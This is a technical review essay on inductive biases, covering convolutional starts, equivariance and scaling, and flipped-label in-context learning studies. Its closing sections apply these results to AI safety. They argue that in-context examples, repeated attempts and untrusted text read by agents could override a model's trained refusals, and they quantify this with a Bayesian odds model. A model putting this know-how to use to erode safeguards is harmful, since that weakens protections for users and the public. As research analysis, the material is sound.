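A convolution covers only a small neighbourhood, but an attention layer, the main component of the transformers used for language, can combine any patch of an image with any other. Convolutional networks learn well from few images because neighbouring pixels usually belong together, but attention can do better when there are many images. Each attention layer has several *heads*. For every patch i, a head computes weights A_ij that add up to 1 and determine how much information the patch takes from each patch j.

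To get both advantages, d'Ascoli and colleagues changed the first ten of a transformer's twelve layers so that each head used

A_ij = (1 − σ(λ)) × content_ij + σ(λ) × position_ij

The content weights depend on what the patches show, and the position weights depend only on where j lies relative to i. The gate, σ(λ) = 1/(1 + e^−λ), is the share of the total weight given to position. λ starts at 1, which makes that share about 73%, and training then adjusts it separately for each head. At the start, each head's position weights are concentrated around one offset, such as one patch up and one to the left, so nine heads together imitate a 3 by 3 kernel.

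The starting value of λ affects how easily training can undo the bias, because the curve σ is nearly flat for large λ. Its slope at 10 is about four thousand times smaller than at 1, so a gate that started at 10 would hardly move. d'Ascoli and colleagues started λ at 1 to keep heads from getting stuck. They had also tried a standard formula that adds content and position before turning them into weights. With that formula, the large position values outweighed the content, and the networks learned faster at first but finished worse. A soft bias can therefore last because training has trouble removing it, even where removing it would lower the loss.

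To follow what happened to the bias, they measured each head's *nonlocality*:

D = (1/L) Σ_i Σ_j A_ij × distance(i, j)

where L is the number of patches. This is the average distance, in patches, from which the head takes its information. A head that always gives half its weight to the patch itself and half to one four patches away has a nonlocality of 2.

After 300 passes through ImageNet, nonlocality had risen in all ten modified layers. It rose most in the first layer and the last few, while the layers in between, especially the second, stayed more local. The average gate fell in every layer and reached about zero in layers 6 to 10, which had practically stopped using position. In layers 1 to 5, some heads kept a high gate. Some heads became less local while still using position, by spreading their weights over a wider area.

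An ordinary transformer with no convolutional start instead became more local in every layer during the first few passes through the data. Its upper layers then became less local again, while its lower layers stayed local. Lower layers therefore ended up fairly local from both starting points, which suggests that locality lowers the loss there and that the modified layers had not simply failed to move away from their convolutional start. The starting point still had some effect, since ConViT remained more local overall than the ordinary network.

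d'Ascoli and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see what each contributed:

| Network | Accuracy, all of ImageNet | Accuracy, 10% of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| New layers, no convolutional start, gate fixed at one half | 81.6% | 54.6% |
| ConViT | 82.2% | 59.7% |
| Convolutional start, new layers frozen | 78.6% | 54.3% |

The convolutional start and the adjustable gate together added 5.1 points with a tenth of the data but only 0.6 with all of it. The frozen network, which could not change its starting pattern, beat ordinary attention by 6.5 points with a tenth of the data and lost by half a point with all of it. Freezing also kept everything else in those layers from changing, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of locality, but it fits the usual expectation that a rigid bias helps most when data are scarce.

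### Symmetries that no weights can break

Written as an equation, equivariance requires that a network f satisfy, for every transformation g in some set and every input x,

f(gx) = g f(x)

A force of 2 newtons east accelerates a 2 kg object at 1 m/s² east. If the whole scene turns 90 degrees so that the force points north, the acceleration should be 1 m/s² north. An ordinary network that predicts acceleration from force isn't guaranteed to follow this rule. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives the example of ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves the arrow (1, 1) unchanged, but it turns (−1, −1), the same arrow after half a turn, into (0, 0).

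An equivariant layer can avoid this by treating each arrow as a unit. It takes arrows v₁, v₂ and so on, and outputs sums of them, uᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ vⱼ, where each weight Mᵢⱼ is a single number. If R is a rotation, then

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ (R vⱼ) = R Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ vⱼ = R uᵢ

This holds for every M, because the weights only scale arrows and add them together. The nonlinear steps between layers multiply each arrow by a number computed from the arrows' lengths and the angles between them, which rotation doesn't change. A chain of such steps is also equivariant, so training can set the weights to anything without breaking the symmetry.

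*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* measured how far training on noisy data moves an ordinary matrix that starts out symmetric. Its distance from the symmetric weights was 0.005 with plain gradient descent and 0.015 with Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately. For an equivariant layer, the distance was exactly 0.

The main alternative is *data augmentation*, training an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the examples. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proves that augmentation can make the training objective symmetric, and that gradient descent starting from equivariant weights then keeps them equivariant. The symmetry in that case depends on the training process and the initial weights.

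### Does scale make built-in symmetry unnecessary?

Many developers now prefer data augmentation to built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, had symmetry built into its architecture. AlphaFold 3's developers found they didn't need it and left it out to simplify the system. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a trend toward augmentation in scientific work with large data sets, where it performs about as well and uses fewer resources.

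An earlier experiment gave only partial support to this view. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, simulated 400,000 scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide. The task was to predict the objects' positions from their positions at two earlier moments. They compared a standard transformer with one of similar structure that is exactly equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts, and trained both with budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. For a budget of C operations, the lowest loss each could reach was about

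standard: 1.03 / C^0.268  equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network's loss was about half the other network's at every budget tested. The formulas imply that its lead shrinks from a factor of 2.3 to 1.8 over that range, but the exponents are uncertain enough that the lead could also be constant.

Augmentation did close the gap in data efficiency. When Brehmer and colleagues fixed compute at 10¹⁸ operations and reduced the number of distinct examples, the standard transformer fell further behind the equivariant network. Rotating and shifting the examples made the transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant network, provided it trained on them thousands of times. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network still performed better.

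That lead is measured in counted operations, and two networks with the same count could differ by a factor of ten in real training time. The equivariant one used the hardware less efficiently. The largest budget was also only a millionth of the 10²⁵ operations that Brehmer and colleagues give for the largest language models of the time. Both networks also had built-in constraints. They ignored the order in which the pieces of a scene were listed, and they forced every object to move rigidly. Forcing rigid motion had improved performance substantially in early tests.

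The strongest evidence against relying on scale for networks to learn symmetry comes from chemistry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecules to predict each molecule's energy and the force on each atom. They fitted the loss to F / C^γ, where C is the compute budget. A better design could lower F, which gives the same proportional advantage at every budget, or raise γ, which makes the advantage grow with compute.

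| Network | How it handles rotation | γ | Fall in loss for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic message-passing network | No built-in symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Equivariant arrows | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, up to four atoms at a time | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Equivariant features with finer angular detail | 0.403 | 60% |

The gap between the first and last rows widens by a factor of about 1.8 with each tenfold increase in compute. The slopes also improved in the same direction when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours on identical hardware, which partly addresses the objection to counting operations.

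Softer ways of encouraging symmetry did not change γ. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a loss term that penalised the basic network for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule. The network learned more from each example, but each training step took six times as much compute and γ stayed the same. In another test, they trained on 1% of the data, repeated 100 times. Augmentation prevented the overfitting that otherwise occurred and restored γ to 0.14, but did not raise it further.

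The four networks differ in more than symmetry, so symmetry may not explain the whole difference in γ. Increasing the angular detail within eSEN alone also raised γ, which makes the comparison more convincing. A bigger limitation is that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out plain transformers because training them became unstable as the models grew.

In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) did get plain transformers to work on data from the same collection of molecules, using a different, two-stage training method. Their networks received atom types, coordinates and overall properties such as charge, but no rule about which atoms interact. A transformer with a billion weights was competitive with eSEN on energies and forces at a matched compute budget. Its early layers mostly used atoms within 6 to 12 ångströms, about the range that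 designers of physics-based networks set by hand. It learned this locality during training, as did the lower layers of d'Ascoli and colleagues' ordinary image network.

Newer results also favour learned symmetry. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained a network on rotated atomic structures to predict quantities such as electron density. Larger versions predicted more accurately and violated the symmetry less. The network matched or beat published reference models while needing less compute to run, and the remaining violations had little effect on most of the physical quantities calculated from its predictions.

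These studies disagree more about the most efficient way to get symmetry than about symmetry itself. None suggests that a large network does better by departing from a symmetry the task really has. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of networks for particle physics, describes a built-in bias as worth having at scale if it lowers the loss by more than a simpler architecture could with the same extra compute.

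### Rotations missing from the training data

Average loss does not capture what an exact constraint guarantees in unfamiliar situations. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* tested this by training an equivariant network with 16,856 weights and an ordinary one with 124,512 to predict how a cloud of points would move. The training examples covered only part of the symmetry group, a 90-degree range of orientations about one axis, and the test used arbitrary rotations. A network that predicted no change would have an error of 1.

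| Training examples | Equivariant, any orientation | Ordinary, familiar orientations | Ordinary, all orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.03 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
| 512 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 3.15 |

One column is enough for the equivariant network because its error cannot depend on orientation. If its prediction for x is f(x) and the right answer is y, then after a rotation R the error is

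‖f(Rx) − Ry‖ = ‖R(f(x) − y)‖ = ‖f(x) − y‖

since rotating an arrow doesn't change its length. The proof spreads the error evenly without making it small. On familiar orientations, the ordinary network was about twice as accurate with 512 examples.

More examples from the same 90 degrees did not reliably help the ordinary network at other orientations. With longer training, its error over all orientations fell to about 0.6 with 2,048 examples and then rose to 0.96 with 8,192. Augmentation over all rotations supplied the orientations the training data had lacked and removed most of the problem, leaving errors on unfamiliar orientations 1.06 to 1.46 times those on familiar ones. These small experiments ran on a laptop, but recordings of a real robot arm gave the same pattern. The equivariant network's error did not change under rotation, while an ordinary network's rose elevenfold.

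### Constraints that don't quite fit

The same study then deliberately made the constraint false by altering the simulated world so that objects also changed shape along one fixed direction in the room. An equivariant network cannot represent this change because it has no way to single out a direction. With 512 examples and the strongest alteration, the equivariant network's error over all orientations was 0.84, up from 0.44 in the symmetric world, while the ordinary network's error fell from 2.25 to 0.94. The equivariant network still did slightly better on unfamiliar orientations, though five runs per setting were too few to establish a winner in any single setting. The ordinary network did better on familiar orientations throughout. Training could not remove the symmetry from the equivariant network, so the harm from the false constraint appeared entirely as error.

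An architecture can also respect a true symmetry and still exclude the right answer. Equivariant networks need a lot of computation to represent fine angular detail, so designers usually set a cutoff, which the symmetry itself doesn't require, and build finer features by multiplying coarser ones. Abbott and colleagues fitted such networks to one arrangement of 64 gold atoms and tested them on 99 others. The networks learned detail below the cutoff, and it carried over to the new arrangements. They could also fit some detail above the cutoff by multiplying features, but on new arrangements those predictions were often no better than predicting zero. In gold, each atom's surroundings are so nearly symmetrical that the coarse features almost cancel out, leaving little to multiply.

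### Why a costly safety constraint is a harder case

For a true symmetry that the architecture represents fully, the best function a network could learn already satisfies the constraint, so unconstrained networks get closer to satisfying it as they grow and their data improves. But a safety constraint that removes something useful for the task raises the lowest loss the system can reach. No amount of data removes this increase, and it becomes a larger share of the total loss as other errors shrink. For example, if the constraint adds 0.01 to the loss, an unconstrained loss of 0.10 becomes 0.11, which is 10% higher. If other improvements reduce the unconstrained loss to 0.001, the constrained loss is 0.011, which is eleven times as high.

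If such a constraint is only a soft bias, training creates pressure to undo it, and more data increase that pressure, as happened to locality in ConViT's upper layers. A hard constraint holds, but another part of the system may recover the lost function, as happened in concept bottlenecks. Performance losses also push developers to weaken constraints, as with SoLU. AlphaFold 3's developers dropped even a correct symmetry to simplify their system.

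A safety constraint is also harder to replace with training examples than a symmetry is. A programmer can generate any rotation of a molecule and knows exactly how the right answer changes, so augmentation can cover the whole group and anyone can check the result. Nobody can generate every situation in which a system might cause harm, or state the right behaviour in each one. The ordinary network trained on 90 degrees of orientations shows that good behaviour on the cases covered in training can be a poor guide to behaviour on the rest. Most safety properties would also be hard to write as an equation like f(gx) = g f(x).

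However, some safety constraints may reduce performance as little as full convolution did in image recognition. The case for the Scientist AI depends on a similar hope, that its training does not push it towards harm. If that is right, scale helps the constraint hold, as it does for a true symmetry. But if dangerous predictors turn out to be slightly more accurate, better training would favour them.

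## Experiments in which examples in the context override what a model learned in training

In-context learning can override a soft bias even without further training. Researchers have studied this mainly by giving models examples with the wrong labels and counting how often the models reverse their answers.

### The flipped-label test

Suppose a prompt asks whether film reviews are positive or negative and gives two examples:

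"Warm, funny and beautifully acted" → negative

"Dull from start to finish" → positive

The model then has to label a new review, such as "a charming story". Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict general text, has given it a strong prior for "positive", but the examples are evidence for "negative". The researchers score the answer against the true label, which is still "positive".

A model that recognises the sentiment of 90% of reviews will score 90% if it ignores the examples and 10% if it follows their reversed labels. Accuracy near 50% means that the model is guessing, because it has stopped relying on the usual meaning of the labels but hasn't adopted the reversed one. Accuracy well below 50% means that the examples have overridden what it learned in training. Averages over several tasks are harder to interpret, since a model that reversed its answers on half the tasks and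 ignored the examples on the other half would also score 50%.

### Does override depend on size?

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex models and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. They used six tasks with two labels each, including classifying sentiment, detecting hate speech and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Each prompt contained 16 examples per label, and the researchers raised the share of reversed labels in steps from 0% to 100%.

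When the examples in its context were labeled correctly, the InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 was right 90.3% of the time. When every label was reversed, its accuracy fell to 22.5%, which means it gave the reversed label in 77.5% of cases. The accuracy of PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while that of small models changed little and often stayed above 50%. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, so they stopped relying on what they had learned in training but did not adopt the reversed labels.

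Wei, Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override training with examples in the context emerges as models grow. The PaLM results are the strongest evidence for this, because the three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion weights) were trained on the same data. Comparisons between model families are weaker evidence. The largest GPT-3 model has about 175 billion weights, but the researchers counted it as "small" because it behaved like the smaller ones. Classifying it that way assumes part of the conclusion. They also didn't know the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models.

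A second experiment replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", so the models had no earlier meaning to overcome. Large models did almost as well as with normal labels, while small models did much worse. Nearly every model did better with unrelated labels than with reversed ones. Models therefore fail to follow reversed labels partly because of the words' usual meanings, and not only because they struggle to learn a rule from examples.

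### Later training can weaken or restore override

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is extra training on many tasks written as instructions. No version of Flan-PaLM fell clearly below 50% accuracy, even when every label was reversed. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 percentage points. Instruction tuning had made the models better at learning from examples, but had strengthened their reliance on the usual meanings of labels even more.

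A model trained to follow instructions can still let examples in the context override what it learned earlier. One InstructGPT model, which had such training, showed the strongest override in the study by Wei, Wei and colleagues. They did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 to measure the effect of instruction tuning, because they couldn't tell what else differed between the models.

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, suggested why instruction tuning might have this effect. Instructions and meaningful labels usually define the task by themselves, so a model can do well in training without using the examples. Their remedy, symbol tuning, removes the instructions and replaces the labels with arbitrary symbols from a set of about 30,000, so the model has to work out the task from the examples. They tuned Flan-PaLM this way on 22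 data sets and tested it on others.

The flipped-label test reversed the labels of both the examples and the test questions, so high accuracy means the model followed the reversal. Symbol tuning raised this accuracy by 26.5 percentage points in the 8-billion-weight model, 33.7 in the 62-billion one and 34.0 in the 540-billion one, although the tuning never used reversed labels. On some data sets, the tuned models clearly overrode what they had learned in training. Their average accuracy was still only about 50%, similar to or slightly better than that of PaLM before instruction tuning.

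After tuning, the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary prompts with instructions and normal labels fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, while the larger models improved slightly. Wei, Hou and colleagues suspect that the small model overfitted and lost some of what it knew. Tuning it took about an hour on 64 chips, a tiny fraction of the computation used in its original training. A developer can therefore strengthen or weaken a model's reliance on a prior with little computation.

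### A theory of why larger models move more easily

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) sought an explanation by analyzing networks simple enough to solve exactly. The first network has one attention layer and learns linear relationships from examples. They measured its size by r, the number of directions in the data that it can use. The best small network uses the r directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. A larger network uses more directions, including some that may not matter for the task.

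Suppose the small network already covers everything useful. With M examples in the prompt and random errors of variance σ² in their labels, a network with r′ directions has an additional error of roughly

(r′ − r)/M × (strength of the signal + σ²)

Each extra direction lets the network pick up chance patterns in the examples, and a larger M averages these patterns out. Shi and colleagues found a similar effect in a two-layer network, where size meant the number of attention heads. They also tested Llama models with 16 examples per prompt, and reversing the labels reduced accuracy more in the larger models. When they inserted an irrelevant sentence into each example, Llama 2 13B mostly attended to the original sentence, while the 70B version attended to both.

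The theory fits prompts in which some labels are wrong at random. Reversing every label creates a consistent rule, and the equations don't predict that larger models will adopt it more readily. The one-layer network's prediction is proportional to the labels, so it reverses when they do, whatever the network's size. The best two-layer network has units in opposite pairs, and its answer stays the same at any size. The one-layer network also has no prior favoring the normal labels over the reversed ones, because its training tasks were equally likely to point either way. The theory may explain why large models are easier to distract, but not why they override a meaning they learned.

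### Predictions that level off

Accuracy records only which label a model ranks first. If "negative" is the reversed label, a model that gives it a probability of 99% and one that gives it 60% both count as following the examples. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore measured the probabilities too. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine tasks and recorded predictions after each example, up to the most the input could hold.

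The models learned the reversed labels well enough to beat guessing. Contrary to what Wei, Wei and colleagues had reported, this included some of the smaller models. But their certainty levelled off lower than it did with normal labels. Models learned arbitrary labels such as A and B more slowly than normal labels but faster than reversed ones, and it made little difference which letter stood for which class. Telling the models in the prompt that the labels were reversed helped when there were few examples, but stopped helping as more were added.

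Kossen and colleagues measured certainty by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the labels. On film reviews, the gap in entropy between reversed and normal labels was 0.52 for Llama 2 7B, 0.48 for 13B and 0.17 for 70B. On news topics, the gap grew with model size, from 0.75 to 0.95 to 1.00. Larger models therefore didn't always come closer to a complete override.

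The researchers concluded from these curves that pretraining leaves a preference that examples cannot fully overcome. Their evidence is strong for the models and input lengths they tested. For longer inputs, the conclusion depends on the curves staying flat, which they couldn't check because their inputs were already at the maximum length.

This is compatible with the large drops in accuracy that Wei, Wei and colleagues found, because a reversed label can rank first while the normal one keeps a substantial probability. How often the normal label appears depends on how the developer turns probabilities into answers. If the reversed label has a probability of 60% and the normal one 40%, a program that always takes the most probable label gives the reversed one every time, while a program that samples labels according to their probabilities gives the normal one in 40% of answers.

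### Small models and a rate that is always zero

The strongest claim on the other side concerns models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight of them on eight tasks, with up to eight examples per prompt, and reported a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. The conclusion was that small models cannot learn reversed labels from examples. But the definition of the rate is

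P(prediction = true label and prediction = reversed label)

In a full reversal, the true label and the reversed label always differ, so no prediction can match both. The formula therefore gives every model a score of zero, whether it follows the reversed examples perfectly, ignores them or guesses, which means the zeros are not evidence about the models.

The accuracy figures in the same study are informative. These are for film reviews, scored against the true labels:

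| Model | Eight correct examples | One reversed | Two reversed | Four reversed | Eight reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
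| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |

The base version of Llama gave the reversed label in 62.6% of cases after eight examples, a partial override. Its instruction-tuned version ended near 50%, which agrees with the earlier finding about Flan-PaLM. The 4-billion-weight Gemma model hardly changed. Accuracy was still falling for every model after eight examples, a quarter of the 32 that Wei, Wei and colleagues put in each prompt.

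Krishna Kumar also calls the models' answers incoherent because they matched neither the true labels nor the reversed ones. This did happen on tasks with three labels, but it cannot happen with two, because the study leaves out unrecognised answers and every remaining answer matches one or the other. On a three-label task that asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the instruction-tuned Llama gave the true label 53.9% of the time, the label the examples called for 23.8%, and the third label the remaining 22%.

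Some low scores don't show override. On hate speech, the 1-billion-weight Gemma model scored 35.9% after eight reversed examples, but it had scored only 30.2% with no examples, so the reversal can't explain its low score.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested whether a model's ability to follow examples that contradict its training depends on its architecture. Transformers use attention, state-space models such as Mamba carry forward a fixed-size summary of earlier text, and hybrid models combine the two. The researchers tested seven models of about 1 to 1.5 billion weights, consistently reversing the labels in both the examples and the test questions. All seven did better with the examples than without them, and the models with attention gained most.

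Those gains don't show whether a model overrode its prior or only dropped it. A model that gives the normal label 70% of the time starts at 30% in this test, so it could gain 20 points by guessing at random. This may be why Mamba2 and the hybrid Zamba2 gained from reversed examples but gained almost nothing from correct ones. The experiment does show that examples in the context can weaken a prior even when a fixed-size summary replaces attention.

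### A minus sign that means plus

Two examples in a prompt can lead a language model to treat a minus sign as a plus sign. In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2026) describes a prompt that states 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, then asks for 8 − 3. GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all answered 11, while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 5.

Over a larger set of such problems, GPT-4 followed the new meaning 45% of the time after one example, 92% after two and 100% after eight. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 35% after two and 88% after eight, so it could also learn the new meaning but needed more examples. When Chang replaced the minus sign with an unfamiliar symbol, all the models answered 11 after two examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo could therefore infer addition from two examples, and its difficulty with the minus sign came from the sign's usual meaning.

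The examples in another prompt fitted more than one rule. Both 33 − 27 = 60 and 11 − 9 = 20 are correct if the minus sign means "add" or if it means "subtract, then multiply by ten". When asked for 15 − 8, two models answered 23 and two answered 70. Examples can lead a model to abandon a symbol's normal meaning without determining which new meaning it adopts.

Puzzles that redefine a symbol are common, and a person who saw the same two lines would probably also answer 11. That answer therefore doesn't mean that the model has learned something false about subtraction. The models in this test, like the largest ones in the other experiments, date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers may differ for current systems.

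### What reinforcement learning does to the balance

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as code that has to pass a test. This training could make a model repeat familiar actions, since those usually succeed, or respond more to evidence, since changing course at the right moment also succeeds. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a game in which they knew both the prior and the best action.

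In one version, a player has a locked chest, a key and a hammer. Normally the key works on 80% of attempts and the hammer never works. In a small share of games the lock has changed, so only the hammer works. A failed attempt always produces the message "nothing", so the player can't tell bad luck from a changed lock. If 5% of locks change, the chance that the player's lock has changed is 21% after one failure with the key and 57% after two.

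If that chance is p, the hammer succeeds on the last attempt with probability p and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − p), so the hammer is better when p is above about 0.44. With 5% of locks changed, the best strategy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player, who switched to the hammer exactly as often as the lock was likely to have changed. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward for getting out of the room. The table gives the probability that the models put on the hammer:

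| Share of locks that change | Failures so far | Chance that the lock has changed | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Before reinforcement learning, the models divided their bets almost exactly in line with the evidence. Afterwards, they bet more heavily on whichever action was more likely to win, which was the familiar action in the first row and the alternative in the other two. Reinforcement learning therefore made the models more decisive without biasing them towards the familiar action.

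The result changed when the training games rarely included a switch. Reinforcement learning compares a group of attempts at the same game and makes the better ones more probable. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the group, so it can learn to switch only from groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. When the training games included a switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch, but none of 90 runs did when the rate was 1 in 232 or lower. In those 90 runs, reinforcement learning reduced the small probability the models had given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

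More training reversed this outcome. With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict a run's chance of learning the switch from the starting model. The chance was 50% when they expected about 35 of the run's groups to contain a winning switch.

Learning was also nearly all-or-nothing. The game had nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with a familiar tool, and in 191 of 210 runs the model learned to switch tools for all nine or for none. In one run, the model had learned a general habit of changing tools after failure, so its probability of switching for one rule rose by 93 percentage points even though it had never tried the alternative tool for that rule during reinforcement learning.

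If these results extend to larger models, a default behaviour could look firmly fixed only because training ended before the model had tried the alternative often enough. The models had at most 85 million weights, and the figure of 35 is specific to this game. The researchers also tested OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pretrained model with 7 billion weights, on single decisions from the game. After one failure, its final version switched 74% of the time when its prior was strong and 95% when its prior was weak. They couldn't train it with reinforcement learning because it often made invalid moves and lost.

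### From labels to safety

The meanings of "positive" and "negative" are among the best-supported things a language model learns, yet a few dozen examples in the context were enough to reverse them in some models. If a safety disposition only makes some answers improbable, nothing in the model's structure prevents examples from overriding it in the same way. Brief tuning can change how well a model resists such examples, so resistance measured in one version may not carry over to the next.

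Experiments on labels don't show how easily a prompt can reverse a model's refusal to help with a weapon. A prompt that labels praise as "negative" is most naturally read as defining a new task, and a helpful assistant should probably go along with it. Developers have little reason to train models against doing so, but they do train models to keep refusing when a prompt encourages them to comply. That could make refusals harder to reverse than labels. However, models are also trained on far less text about refusing than text that uses ordinary words in their usual sense, which could make refusals easier to reverse. Only tests on refusals can show which effect is larger.

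Like the CV studies, flipped-label experiments give no evidence that a model has goals of its own. The effect also lasts only while the examples remain in the model's input. In a new conversation without them, the model goes back to what it learned in training.

The 50% threshold matters less for safety than it does in these experiments. A model that loses its learned preference against dangerous answers and responds at random is already unsafe, even though these experiments wouldn't count it as overriding its training. The preference that survived in Kossen and colleagues' tests wouldn't be much protection either. If a model still refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer.

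Developers also rely on the context when they put rules for good behaviour in the prompt. Kossen and colleagues warn that such rules may fail to overcome what the model learned in pretraining, and that later input from a user could easily undo them. In another of their experiments, models saw equal numbers of normal and reversed examples, and the models' predictions leaned towards whichever kind came last. A developer's rules usually come first in the input, while an agent often reads a web page or file that someone else wrote just before it acts.

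## Why context can outweigh a prior, and when it cannot

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can explain how a few dozen examples reverse something a model learned from billions of words. On this account, the prior counts only once, while each new example adds to the evidence against it.

### The odds calculation

Suppose a learner has two hypotheses about a page of labelled film reviews: the labels are normal, or someone has reversed them. The odds of reversal are the probability that the labels are reversed divided by the probability that they are normal. Suppose also that 80% of labels look wrong on a reversed page and 20% on a normal one. A label that looks wrong is then four times as likely on a reversed page. This number is the *likelihood ratio*, L, and each such label multiplies the odds by it. After n of them,

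posterior odds = prior odds × Lⁿ

provided the labels are independent of each other once the kind of page is known. With L = 4, the probability of reversal grows like this:

| Examples | Prior odds of one in a million | Prior odds of one in a billion | Prior of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 8 | 6% | 0.007% | 0 |
| 10 | 51% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 12 | 94% | 1.7% | 0 |
| 15 | 99.9% | 52% | 0 |

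If each example multiplies the odds by four, ten examples bring prior odds of one in a million to about even, because 4¹⁰ is about a million. Prior odds a thousand times smaller require only five more examples, since 4⁵ is about a thousand, but no number of examples can raise a prior of zero.

The change is also sudden. In the first column, the probability is 0.1% after five examples, then climbs from 6% after eight to 94% after twelve. Someone who tested this learner with five examples would conclude that context hardly affects it.

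The number of examples needed to reach even odds is

n = ln(1 / prior odds) / ln L

so the strength of each example matters a great deal. With prior odds of one in a million and a ratio of 1.1, it takes 145 examples, and with a ratio of exactly 1 no number is enough. A designer who wants a disposition to survive long contexts therefore gains little by making the alternative less probable. It helps more to make each example weaker evidence, and removing the alternative from the support would settle the matter.

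### What post-training changes

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the odds calculation into a formula they could fit to real models. After n examples of a task, the probability that the model gives to the next example is

p(n) = [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn)]

As in the calculation above, after n examples of a task, the odds of that task are (ρ₊/ρ₋) × (P₊/P₋)^(Kn). Here ρ₊ is the task's prior and ρ₋ is the prior of its competitors. P₊ is the probability the model would give to a correct example if it were certain of the task, and P₋ is the probability it would give if it were certain of a competitor. K is the efficiency of learning from context. Each example counts as K updates, which can be more or less than one.

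If the prior ρ₊ is small, the curve starts near P₋ and ends at P₊. Lowering the prior delays the rise but doesn't lower the end point. On this account, a small prior alone cannot explain why certainty levelled off in Kossen and colleagues' tests with reversed labels. The models must also have had a lower P₊ for reversed labels, or have stopped following the formula.

The formula separates two possible effects of post-training, the training a developer applies after pretraining, on an unwanted behaviour. Post-training might lower the behaviour's prior, or it might damage the model's knowledge of how to carry it out, which would lower P₊. Arora and colleagues first looked at this in small transformers that they trained from scratch on equal shares of text from five artificial generators. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as expected from the equal shares. The formula also predicted the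 rest of a learning curve from its first 5% better than three alternatives did.

They then trained the models further on text from only one generator. Small amounts of this training changed the models' prior much more than their knowledge of the other generators, and larger models needed more of it before the prior changed. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, reduced the probability of correct examples for all five generators, including the favoured one, and made every formula fit worse. Post-training can therefore damage knowledge as well as lower a prior.

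Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned model had a lower prior for unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples in the context, the fitted probability of those behaviours still rose to its maximum. Tuning had therefore made them less likely at the start without making them harder to learn from context. They suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computation, compared with pretraining, to do more.

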